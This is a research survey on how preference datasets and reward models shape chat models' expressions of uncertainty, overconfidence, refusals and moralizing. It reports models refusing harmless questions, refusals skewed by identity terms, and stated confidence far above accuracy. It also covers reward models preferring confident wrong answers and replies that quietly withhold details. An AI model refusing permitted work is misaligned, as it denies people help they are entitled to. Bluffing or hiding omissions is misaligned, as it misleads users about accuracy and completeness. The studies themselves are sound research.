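Movva and colleagues found features related to uncertainty in most of the datasets they audited. The table shows how each one changes a reply's win rate, with length held constant.

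| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 |
| Chatbot Arena | Cautious, noncommittal framing, including disclaimers | −21 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
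| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's preferences and circumstances | +1 |

Several of these descriptions cover both expressing doubt and failing to answer. A reply that names the right city and adds "I think" is uncertain, and so is one that says only "I'm not sure", but the second is much less useful. The audit doesn't separate them, so the 14 points in HH-RLHF could come mostly from replies that didn't answer the question.

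Clarifying questions show a similar pattern. In HH-RLHF, avoiding generic requests to "tell me more" raised the win rate by 4 points, and so did asking the user why. Giving specific content, including targeted questions, raised it by 6 points. Some of these small effects may be noise, but they suggest that crowdworkers objected to generic questions more than to questions in general. This preference doesn't clearly conflict with Anthropic's instructions, since the company itself preferred a rough flight price to a bare statement that the model could not look it up.

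Findeis and colleagues measured confidence and the admission of limits or uncertainty as two separate traits. Annotators in Chatbot Arena, MultiPref and PRISM all favored confidence, but only Chatbot Arena's voters clearly penalized admissions of doubt. On Chatbot Arena, confidence had a strength of 0.10 and admitting limits had a strength of −0.05. The study's kappa values imply that when two replies differed in confidence, the more confident one won about 62% of the time on Chatbot Arena, 65% in MultiPref and 61% in PRISM. When two replies differed in admitting limits, the one that admitted more won about 41% of the time on Chatbot Arena, 53% in MultiPref and 48% in PRISM.

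Part of this preference for confidence may be a preference for correct answers, because the AI annotator often judged the same reply to be both more confident and more accurate. The annotator's judgments are also imperfect. One of the researchers labeled 100 comparisons by hand, and the annotator picked the same reply as the researcher in 80% of those where both considered confidence relevant. This check covered ten traits, which did not include admitting limits.

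### How a sensible preference can go wrong

Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid all uncertainty, although annotators may only have wanted a helpful answer where one was possible. Suppose, for example, that 100 pairs each contain one hedged reply. In 80 of them, the hedged reply doesn't answer the question and loses 70% of the time. In the other 20, it does answer, and annotators choose it half the time because they don't mind the hedge. Hedged replies then lose 66 of the 100 comparisons.

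A reward model that detects only the hedge will score hedged replies lower by $\ln(66/34)$, or about 0.66, even when they are useful answers. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.5, an ideal policy that started out hedging half its answers would hedge 21% of them, and at 0.1 it would hedge almost none. The reward model could avoid this mistake by learning to distinguish non-answers from useful hedged answers, but it has few examples that separate the two.

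Annotators can also reward bluffing while trying to follow a good rule. LAION told rankers to place an admission of ignorance below a correct answer and above a wrong one. Let $q$ be the chance that a model's guess is right and $d$ the chance that a ranker notices a wrong answer. A ranker who follows the rule but takes unnoticed errors for correct answers will place the guess above "I don't know" with probability

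$$q + (1-q)(1-d) = 1 - d(1-q)$$

If the guess is right 30% of the time and rankers notice 40% of errors, the guess wins 72% of comparisons, even though the rankers in this example have no preference for confident answers. If they notice fewer than half of all errors, guessing wins more often than not, however rarely the model is right. LAION told volunteers who rated single replies to skip any whose accuracy they couldn't judge, but did not repeat this in its rules for ranking. Anthropic's researchers expected little fact-checking from their crowdworkers, so those workers may also have noticed few errors.

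### Where overconfidence begins

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, traced overconfidence in finished chat models back to preference data. This is a different team from the one behind LIMA. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of answers contained any expression of certainty or uncertainty, which is unsurprising because the prompt ended with "Answer:" and called for a single letter.

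The researchers then used 48 other prompts, most of which asked the models to express how certain they were. On average, 20% of replies contained an expression of certainty, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained one of uncertainty. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the uncertain ones 32%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The models' wording therefore gave some indication of whether an answer was right, but nearly half of their confident answers were wrong.

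To find out how people interpret expressions of certainty and uncertainty, Zhou and colleagues recruited 25 participants for a trivia game about capital cities. Participants saw only the start of a reply by an AI agent called Marvin, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on it or look up the answer. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time after an expression of certainty or a plain opening like "The answer is", and about 10% of the time after an expression of uncertainty. A model's reply can therefore sound certain simply because it contains no hedge.

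In further games, participants saw whole answers and learned after each round whether Marvin had been right. Marvin gave five misleading signals in the first 20 rounds and reliable ones in the last 30. When the early mistakes were overconfident, participants made the right decision in 86% of the reliable rounds. When Marvin had been too hesitant about correct answers, they did so in 98%. Early overconfidence harmed people's later decisions more than early hesitancy did, though each game had only 25 players.

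To locate the source, the researchers compared three OpenAI models: the base model davinci; text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning; and text-davinci-003, which also had RLHF. The first two expressed uncertainty more often than certainty, while text-davinci-003 expressed certainty more often. Llama 2's base and chat models differed in the same way, but Meta trained the chat models on both demonstrations and preferences, so only the OpenAI comparison points to RLHF in particular.

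Ouyang and colleagues had reported the opposite problem in InstructGPT, which sometimes told users that a simple question had no single answer. They suspected, but did not test, that contractors had rewarded hedged replies because OpenAI told them to reward humility, and that the reward model had learned this preference. Both accounts could be right, because listing several possible answers is different from saying "I think". Zhou and colleagues counted phrases like "I think" in replies to multiple-choice questions with one correct answer.

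They then examined four preference datasets behind OpenAssistant's reward model, including HH-RLHF. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Annotators therefore mildly disliked "I'm not sure" but didn't favor "I'm certain". If Findeis and colleagues' AI annotator, like the trivia players, took plain statements as confident ones, this result fits their finding that annotators favor confidence. One of the four datasets is synthetic, so people may not have made some of these choices.

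The reward model penalized hedging far more than the annotators did. Zhou and colleagues had it score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain replies averaged 4.03, replies with an expression of certainty 0.82, and replies with an expression of uncertainty −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 5.89-point gap between plain and uncertain replies predicts a 99.7% chance that a person would choose the plain one. In the datasets, annotators chose the hedged text about 47% of the time, assuming few pairs had hedges in both texts.

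The two figures aren't fully comparable. A hedge about a capital city probably suggests ignorance more strongly than one in a long reply about careers. The reward model also penalized added expressions of certainty, so part of the gap is a penalty for any extra phrase. Still, a mild preference in the data seems to have become a strong one in the reward model, before reinforcement learning could amplify it further.

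### Newer reward models and chat models

More recent reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used and one that led a major reward-model benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers on four sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. A good reward model should rank the versions in this order:

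$$r(\text{correct}) \ge r(\text{correct, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong})$$

All five reward models favored a direct wrong answer over a hedged wrong answer. When the researchers hedged only the correct answer, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had found a related bias, in which reward models favored high stated confidence regardless of the reply's quality.

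Fein and colleagues could remove much of the bias without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity $h$ over hedged answers and over direct ones, and took the difference, scaled to length one, as a direction $p$. They then removed that direction from the activity before the model computed its score:

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

Afterward, the reward model scored direct answers above hedged ones on questions where it had originally ranked the correct answer first, and hedged answers above direct ones on questions it had got wrong. Its activity evidently held some information about when hedging was appropriate, which the general penalty had masked. The same method did not work well for sycophancy, which suggests that the penalty for hedging is a simpler bias. These experiments don't show where the penalty came from, since reward models can learn from other models'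 choices as well as people's.

If such rewards shape chat models, we would expect chat training to raise the confidence that models state. In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their chat versions. They fixed each model's answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model for the probability that the answer was correct. Each cell below gives the base model's figure, then the chat version's.

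| Model | Measure | School science | Academic subjects | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 64.1% → 68.4% | 70.8% → 75.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Stated confidence | 49.2% → 90.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 46.8% → 91.1% |
| Mistral 7B | Accuracy | 80.1% → 83.4% | 59.6% → 59.7% | 57.4% → 69.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Stated confidence | 76.6% → 93.8% | 84.9% → 91.5% | 47.9% → 92.2% |
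| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy | 80.6% → 81.6% | 71.8% → 71.7% | 85.2% → 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Stated confidence | 49.6% → 60.4% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 27.4% → 39.0% |

Stated confidence rose in all nine cases. The chat versions of Llama and Mistral gave their confidence as 90% to 94% on every test, although their accuracy ranged from 60% to 83%. These figures seem to reflect a manner of speaking more than what the models know. On school science, the increase happened to make Llama's stated confidence more accurate, because the base model's had been far too low. Qwen's chat version remained underconfident on all three tests, so chat training does not always produce overconfidence.

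The base models' figures may be unreliable, because a model that only continues text may not be giving an estimate when it responds to the question. The comparison also covers chat training as a whole, so it can't show whether training on demonstrations or training on preferences raised the numbers.

### Safety caveats

Movva and colleagues list no feature that isolates warnings about medicine, law or other risky subjects, so their audit doesn't show whether annotators dislike being told to see a doctor. The closest feature is the cautious framing for which replies lost 21 points on Chatbot Arena, but it combines disclaimers with hypotheticals and attributing claims to other people.

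The evidence is better about disclaimers in which the assistant describes itself, which LAION required on high-risk topics. In PRISM, replies that did not mention being an AI had a win rate 8 points higher. In Tülu 3's preference data, where GPT made the choices, statements about being an AI and its abilities or limits lowered the win rate by 20 points. This suggests that a developer who collected demonstrations under LAION's rule and then trained on ordinary preference data would first teach the model to add these disclaimers and then discourage it from using them.

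### Declining to take sides

PRISM's annotators often discussed contentious subjects, so their choices are the most useful for judging neutrality. Win rates were 8 points lower for replies that asserted definitive opinions and 14 points lower for replies that declined to express any personal opinion on a controversial topic. A neutral, formal tone without partisan language raised the win rate by 9 points. Annotators also favored substance. Win rates were 11 points higher for replies that directly addressed a question about abortion and 18 points lower for replies that said little about Israel and Palestine.

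PRISM's annotators would probably have marked down the reply LAION prescribes for insistent users, that the assistant has no personal opinions. It is less clear whether they would have liked the two-viewpoint rule. Movva and colleagues interpret the annotators' preference for neutral language as a preference for several viewpoints, but failing to present both sides' arguments, the feature that most directly captures this preference, had no effect on the win rate. Annotators may have cared more about a calm tone than about a balanced list of arguments.

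One PRISM feature, described as avoiding personal opinions in a neutral, informational tone, lowered the win rate by 8 points, but another with almost the same description raised it by 5. The two sets of replies must differ in some way that the descriptions miss, so a developer would have to read examples before acting on either number.

OpenAssistant's developers ran a small test of whether their data produced a neutral model. They gave a model trained on it some of the political orientation tests that other researchers had used on ChatGPT. They standardized the prompts, sampled several answers to each question and kept the majority answer. They found the model's political leanings "more balanced and varied" than ChatGPT's, but stress that the results are very preliminary and that researchers have not agreed on how to run such tests.

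That warning is justified, because a balanced score could come from the two-viewpoint rule, but also from volunteers with differing politics, from the base model, or from answers that vary at random. Taking the majority answer hides some of the random variation, since a model that agrees with a statement six times out of ten gets the same result as one that always agrees. The tests also require a position on each statement, whereas LAION wanted the assistant not to adopt one. A better test would use open questions and count how often the model gives two viewpoints without endorsing either.

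### Whether demonstrations teach hedging

The findings on uncertainty come mostly from preference data, but LAION also told volunteers to include caveats in the replies they wrote as demonstrations. No study appears to have measured whether a model trained on those demonstrations hedges more than one trained on similar replies without the caveats. Ouyang and colleagues wrote in 2022 that more research was needed on how different instructions affect annotators' data and ultimately the model, and this is still true for hedging.

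Models can learn hedges from examples. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues added hedges to answers that chat models had generated, then fine-tuned the models on these hedged answers. They wanted a model to hedge when its own answers varied from one attempt to the next, and they report that it learned to do so without changing which answers it gave. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges match their accuracy poorly by default, and that fine-tuning or explicit prompting improves the hedges.

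Hedges in crowdsourced demonstrations are not tied to what the model knows. When an OpenAssistant volunteer wrote that a claim was unverified, this reflected what the volunteer had been able to check, and the model might know more or less about the subject. A model that imitated LAION's warnings on high-risk topics could hedge a correct medical answer and still state a wrong historical date confidently.

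An older comparison, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023), did include OpenAssistant's data. It tested calibration, meaning how well the probabilities a model assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse. Alpaca's data did the most harm and OpenAssistant's did less, and the researchers attribute the difference to Alpaca's more uniform instructions. A model's probabilities can be well calibrated even if it never says "I think", so this result doesn't show whether LAION's rules changed the model's wording.

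The missing experiment would be easy to run because OpenAssistant's conversations are public. Researchers could delete the caveats and disclaimers from one copy, leave them in another, and fine-tune the same base model on each. Counting hedges in the two models' answers to medical and everyday questions would show whether the model learned the caveats and whether it limited them to the topics LAION intended. Training both models on the same annotator preference data afterward would show how much of the hedging remains.

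## Refusing, moralizing and complying

Annotators mostly agree that an assistant should sound confident, but public preference datasets differ on whether it should refuse a harmful request. Refusing is a separate trait from moralizing, since an assistant can refuse a request without blaming the user, or comply fully and still add a lecture.

### Opposite preferences about refusal

Movva and colleagues found that in HH-RLHF, replies that engaged with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing had a win rate 14 points lower. On Chatbot Arena, refusing lowered a reply's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect they found there, and avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay lowered it by 14 points. The roleplay effect did not change when the researchers removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal, so some visitors wanted the sexual content itself and weren't just annoyed at being turned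 down.

The researchers read the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic request, while the other model's reply often contained unsafe material. Visitors overwhelmingly chose the less safe reply. In these pairs, then, they were not punishing refusals of harmless requests, though such refusals may be more common in pairs with a weaker signal.

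Anthropic's red-teaming workers asked about crimes only to provoke the model, so they lost nothing when it refused. Visitors to Chatbot Arena usually want their requests met, and people who might be harmed by the answers don't get to vote. The same person could therefore favor refusals as a red-teamer and vote against them on Chatbot Arena. This makes the contrast better evidence for the effect of instructions than for a difference in taste between crowdworkers and the public.

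In Anthropic's procedure, each conversation continued from the reply the worker had picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. They advised others developing harmless assistants to have workers mostly pick the reply that improves the conversation.

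Developers who combine the two datasets may get a policy much closer to what one dataset would produce than to what the other would. Suppose refusals win 57% of the relevant comparisons in HH-RLHF (a 14-point lead) and 34.5% on Chatbot Arena (a 31-point deficit). With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, an ideal policy that started out refusing half of such requests would refuse 94% after training on HH-RLHF alone and 0.2% after training on Chatbot Arena alone. In an equal mixture, refusals would win about 46% of comparisons, and the policy would refuse 15% of requests. The requests in the two datasets aren't interchangeable, but the example shows how a slight majority in the mixture could have a large effect on how often the policy refuses.

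### Relabeling a thousand votes

Movva and colleagues tested whether they could repair the Chatbot Arena data. They first trained a reward model, based on Llama-3.2-3B, on the unaltered votes. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, a set of tests for reward models, it picked the right reply 8.9% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, so the model had learned to prefer unsafe replies.

The researchers then found the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and swapped the chosen and rejected replies. After they did this for 1,000 pairs, the safety score rose to 46.2%. Scores on the other tests, including math and following instructions, stayed within the original model's margin of error.

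Sycophancy was much harder to remove in Blank and colleagues' experiment, where deleting up to 60,000 suspect pairs had little effect. The preference against refusals, by contrast, seems to be concentrated in pairs that a developer can find. But the repaired reward model was still wrong more than half the time, and the researchers who repaired it did not train a chat model with it. Its higher safety score also doesn't rule out that it now scores refusals too highly in general. The new labels record the researchers' judgment that the voters chose badly, so they are no longer votes.

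The same swap changed the site's ranking of chat models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places. Of the 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points. A developer who wants a high ranking therefore has a reason to make a model refuse less, even if the developer doesn't train it on the votes.

### What a reward model learns from HH-RLHF

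Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared two reward models from OpenAssistant. The first had learned from three datasets about answering questions, summarizing and following instructions. The second had learned from those and HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo labeled the conversations in 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features, including harmlessness, helpfulness, refusal and eloquence. The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to a reward model's score:

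$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $r(t_i)$ is the score of a conversation from pair $i$, and $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the conversation has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever the two versions of the conversation share, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature's imprint, is the number of points the feature adds to the score when the other features stay the same.

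The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first reward model and 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures correspond to preferring the harmless version 30% and 89% of the time. Data with no safety purpose had produced a reward model that gave harmless text lower scores, and HH-RLHF reversed this. The second reward model also put more weight on refusing and penalized sexually explicit text and breaches of privacy. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

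The second reward model still scored the rejected reply higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43% for the first. In 8% of pairs, it made a mistake that the first had not. Some of these apparent mistakes may be annotator errors. Where both reward models contradicted the human choice, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator only 34% of the time, compared with 86% where both matched it. It also found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs. But language models can share a bias, so their agreement does not prove that the annotators were wrong.

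A final test suggests that the reward model partly rewarded a positive tone rather than harmlessness and helpfulness. When the researchers had another language model reword 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning, the reward model's agreement with annotators fell by three points. Of the changes they tracked, only shifts in how positive the text sounded clearly made errors more likely.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

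Training a model to refuse can also cause false refusals. Complaints about this were mostly anecdotal until *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced a test with 250 safe questions of ten kinds, such as how to kill weeds, how to steal a car in a video game, or where to buy a can of coke. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, because a model that answers everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The table shows how often models from that year refused the safe questions.

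| Model | Refused fully | Refused in part |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without it | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 declined to explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty, "whether in a video game or in real life". Mistral 7B rarely refused a safe question, but it also complied with the most unsafe ones. GPT-4 did best overall, refusing all but one of the unsafe questions. Röttger and colleagues conclude that models react too strongly to particular words. Their results can't show which training data caused this, and data is not the only influence, since system prompts also had an effect.

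In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples from the Alpaca dataset, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. The safety prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming workers, but GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the replies, most of which were refusals. The researchers thought the replies in HH-RLHF itself were too generic to demonstrate a good refusal.

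Without safety examples in the training data, 44 of the model's first 50 replies to malicious instructions were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 examples made replies much less harmful and did not noticeably reduce general ability. With 2,000 examples, about 9% of the training data, the model was overly cautious in response to more than half of 50 safe questions from an early version of XSTest. At least for this base model and these replies, a small amount of safety data was useful, and it was easy to add too much.

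Safety examples phrased as questions protected the model less against harmful commands than examples phrased as commands did. Even the model trained without safety examples gave safe answers when asked whether it believed a hateful claim, but it would argue for such a claim when told to.

Human preference data can cause false refusals too. Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older base models on only the helpfulness conversations in HH-RLHF, then on the full dataset. They chose models without extensive safety training so that any refusals would come from the data. Each cell gives the refusal rate on XSTest after training on the helpfulness data alone, then after training on the full dataset.

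| Base model | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.1% → 33.7% | 0.1% → 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% → 16.0% | 1.4% → 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% → 26.0% | 1.0% → 62.5% |

The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear when a model is confused. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 often apologized for not understanding the question, so its apparent caution was partly an inability to answer. This is to be expected, since many of the preferred replies in the data also failed to answer.

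False refusals were also more common for questions about some groups of people than others. The researchers substituted 50 identity terms into XSTest's safe questions about discrimination. GPT-2, trained on the full dataset, refused 92% of those that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the red-teaming prompts, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpfulness prompts. When the researchers removed all conversations with an identity term in the prompt, refusals fell for almost every group. GPT-2's refusals of unsafe questions also fell, from 61% to 49%.

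The model learned this behavior because crowdworkers playing hostile users often wrote about minorities, which led it to associate words about minorities with danger. Anthropic did not ask for the behavior, and no annotator had to prefer it. An audit of only the guidelines or annotators' preferences among replies would miss this cause, because it lies in the users' messages.

### The words that cause false refusals

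A typical safety reply combines a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", with an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested the two parts separately. They took 256 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples, edited the replies into several versions, and fine-tuned base models on each version together with 1,024 general examples. The table shows how many requests the models then answered. The harmful columns give figures for the benchmarks AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, in that order, and the harmless columns give figures for XSTest and a similar test, OKTest.

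| Safety replies in the training data | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful answered | Llama 3.1 8B: harmless answered | Mistral 7B: harmful answered | Mistral 7B: harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal statement, then reasons | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Refusal statement alone | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Reasons, then refusal statement | 2%, 4% | 60%, 54% | 3%, 2% | 60%, 60% |
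| Reasons alone | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Reasons alone, naming the requested act | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |

Removing the stock statement greatly reduced false refusals but slightly increased how often models answered harmful requests. The reduction did not come from a general loss of caution. On four tests with prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Llama complied 20% of the time after training on reasons alone and 21% after training on reasons and the stock statement. Reasons worked best when they named the act, as in "counterfeiting money is illegal", instead of criticizing "this kind of behavior".

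If every reply to a training prompt containing "kill" or "steal" starts the same way, the model can predict that opening from the word alone, without working out what the user wants. Kim and Kim tested this by finding which word in each of 79 harmless XSTest questions most influenced the start of the reply. That word was a superficially risky one in 61% of cases after training with refusal statements, and in none after training on reasons alone.

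A repeated opening can make a model answer fewer harmless questions even when the opening isn't a refusal. When the researchers began every reasons-only safety reply with "Thank you for asking!", the share of harmless XSTest questions that Llama answered fell from 71% to 44%. Using 15 differently worded refusal statements reduced the share less than repeating one, but still lowered it to 55%. In another test, they added the refusal statement only where the prompt contained a chosen word. When that word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% when it had seen no refusal statements. The results for "money" are less clear, because compliance on those questions dropped whichever word they chose.

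These results show that a model can pick up a habit from the format of a dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo's stock phrases made other models misread harmless questions, a side effect nobody had intended. OpenAssistant's preference for warnings over refusals might have avoided some of this, but no one seems to have tested it.

### Measuring the lecture

Removing refusal statements does not remove moralizing. When asked how to blow up a house, Kim and Kim's reasons-only model generated a warning that this was "highly illegal and dangerous" and an instruction to follow the law. A developer could therefore reduce false refusals and still have a model that moralizes.

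The 2023 models already showed that a model can refuse without moralizing. Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals on XSTest were a single apologetic sentence, while other models often refused at length. Mistral 7B objected to mocking "the idea of a legume being president" when asked why black beans should never be president.

Many evaluations still combine refusing and moralizing in one measure. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale of refusal severity whose worst grade includes blocking safe requests, scolding the user and ending the conversation. A reply that scolds the user and then answers in full has no obvious place on this scale.

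Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, measured how models refuse. They sent 200 harmful prompts to 16 models and had GPT-5.5 classify the replies, after checking its labels against human ones. The models declined 77% of the time. Of these refusals, 70% gave an ethical or legal reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules and 1% cited inability. Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical reasons in 92% of its refusals, while GPT-4o gave no reason in 92%. This difference again suggests that how a model refuses depends on its developer's choices.

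OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologized in more than 90% of their refusals. By early 2026, the rate had fallen to between 0% and 4%. Across all 16 models, 55% of refusals offered to help with something else, and 39% supplied a safer alternative straight away.

Giving an ethical reason for a refusal isn't always lecturing, since saying that a request is illegal may be the shortest honest explanation. The prompts in this study were also all harmful, so it doesn't show how often models moralize about harmless ones. Li and colleagues are more concerned about cases where judging the user could do damage. About 40% of refusals in conversations about suicide and self-harm presented the user's request as wrong, although clinical guidance recommends a nonjudgmental attitude. Even apparent sympathy could come across as an accusation, as when a model refused a violent request and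 recommended a mental health professional.

The measures of moralizing are also less certain than the count of apologies. GPT-5.5 and human coders agreed well about whether a reply condemned the request (kappa 0.79), but less about whether it steered the user toward a morally better action (kappa 0.59). A second language model found only 6 of the 20 cases of steering that people had identified.

Users seem to accept a refusal more readily when it comes with an explanation or some general information. In an experiment with about 600 participants, *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that explained refusals left a better impression than unexplained ones. Refusing more often made no significant difference overall, though participants with a strong need for definite answers reacted worse to frequent refusals. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) compared five kinds of reply, from a flat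 refusal to full compliance. One kind gives general information but withholds the details that would make it usable, without saying so. According to Li and colleagues' summary, users preferred such replies to an unexplained refusal. These replies avoid lecturing the user, but they create what *Let Them Down Easy!* calls an illusion of compliance, so the user may not realize that anything is missing.

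People can also dislike a lecture from an assistant that hasn't refused them anything. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot challenged participants' everyday choices, such as what to eat or whether to vote. Some felt shamed or found it rude, and one complained, "I did not need a lesson on spending". These individual comments don't show how common the reaction was. The experiments on explanations also don't separate moral judgment from other reasons, so it remains unclear whether users would prefer the same explanation without the blame.

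It is also unclear whether annotators taught models to moralize. *Constitutional AI* (2022) suggests that Anthropic's crowdworkers had encouraged a different fault by rewarding evasive replies to harmful prompts. Anthropic then replaced their harmlessness judgments with those of a model guided by written principles, aiming for an assistant that would engage with such prompts and explain its objections. Claude Opus 4.6 often gives ethical reasons, which fits that aim. If there is a connection, the moralizing comes more from the developer's instructions than from crowdworkers.

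### Datasets with the refusals removed

In 2023, some developers of open models removed ShareGPT conversations in which ChatGPT refused a request, moralized or described itself as an AI, and trained on the rest. Bianchi and colleagues note that models trained on unfiltered ShareGPT data inherit some of ChatGPT's guardrails. Vicuna, for example, would not explain how to kill someone. Filtering removes the examples from which models learn these guardrails, including justified refusals, which are hard to separate from the others.

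Training data can produce a compliant model without containing anything harmful. Chehbouni and colleagues trained models on helpfulness conversations alone, and the models refused almost nothing. Bianchi and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary instructions was unsafe. A model that has learned to do what users ask will often comply with harmful requests too, unless some of its training discourages this.

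Some developers consider fewer refusals an improvement. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes a benchmark of 166 prompts in 32 categories that leading models usually refuse. The benchmark counts answering as success, except in the categories for harm to minors, human trafficking and exploitation, and suicide and self-harm, where it rewards refusal. With reasoning on, Hermes 4 scored 57.1, compared with 11.3 for GPT-5 and 15.4 for Claude Opus 4.1.

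The argument for compliance is that a model rarely knows why someone is asking. Novelists, historians and security researchers have good reasons to ask about crimes, and a refusal treats them as suspects. Refusals can also be unfair, as the results for African American and Hispanic people show. Li and colleagues cite research on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get around rules, even unjust or absurd ones.

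One argument for keeping some refusals is that a harmful answer often hurts someone other than the person it benefits. Bianchi and colleagues argue that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to get harmful output from it. Many users have good reasons for asking, but a developer has to consider the rare user who means harm, especially when that harm could be severe. Developers who delete every refusal from the training data lose the chance to teach the model to tell these cases apart.

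Both sides want some requests refused, and both would object to refusing a question about killing weeds. They disagree about the requests in between, and neither kind of preference data can settle that. Chatbot Arena's votes record what users wanted, but not how the replies might harm other people. Anthropic's red-teaming choices show which reply looked more harmful and leave out the effect of a refusal on a user with a legitimate need. Movva and colleagues class the votes for sexual roleplay as potentially unsafe, but a company running a service for adults could treat the same votes as ordinary customer feedback.
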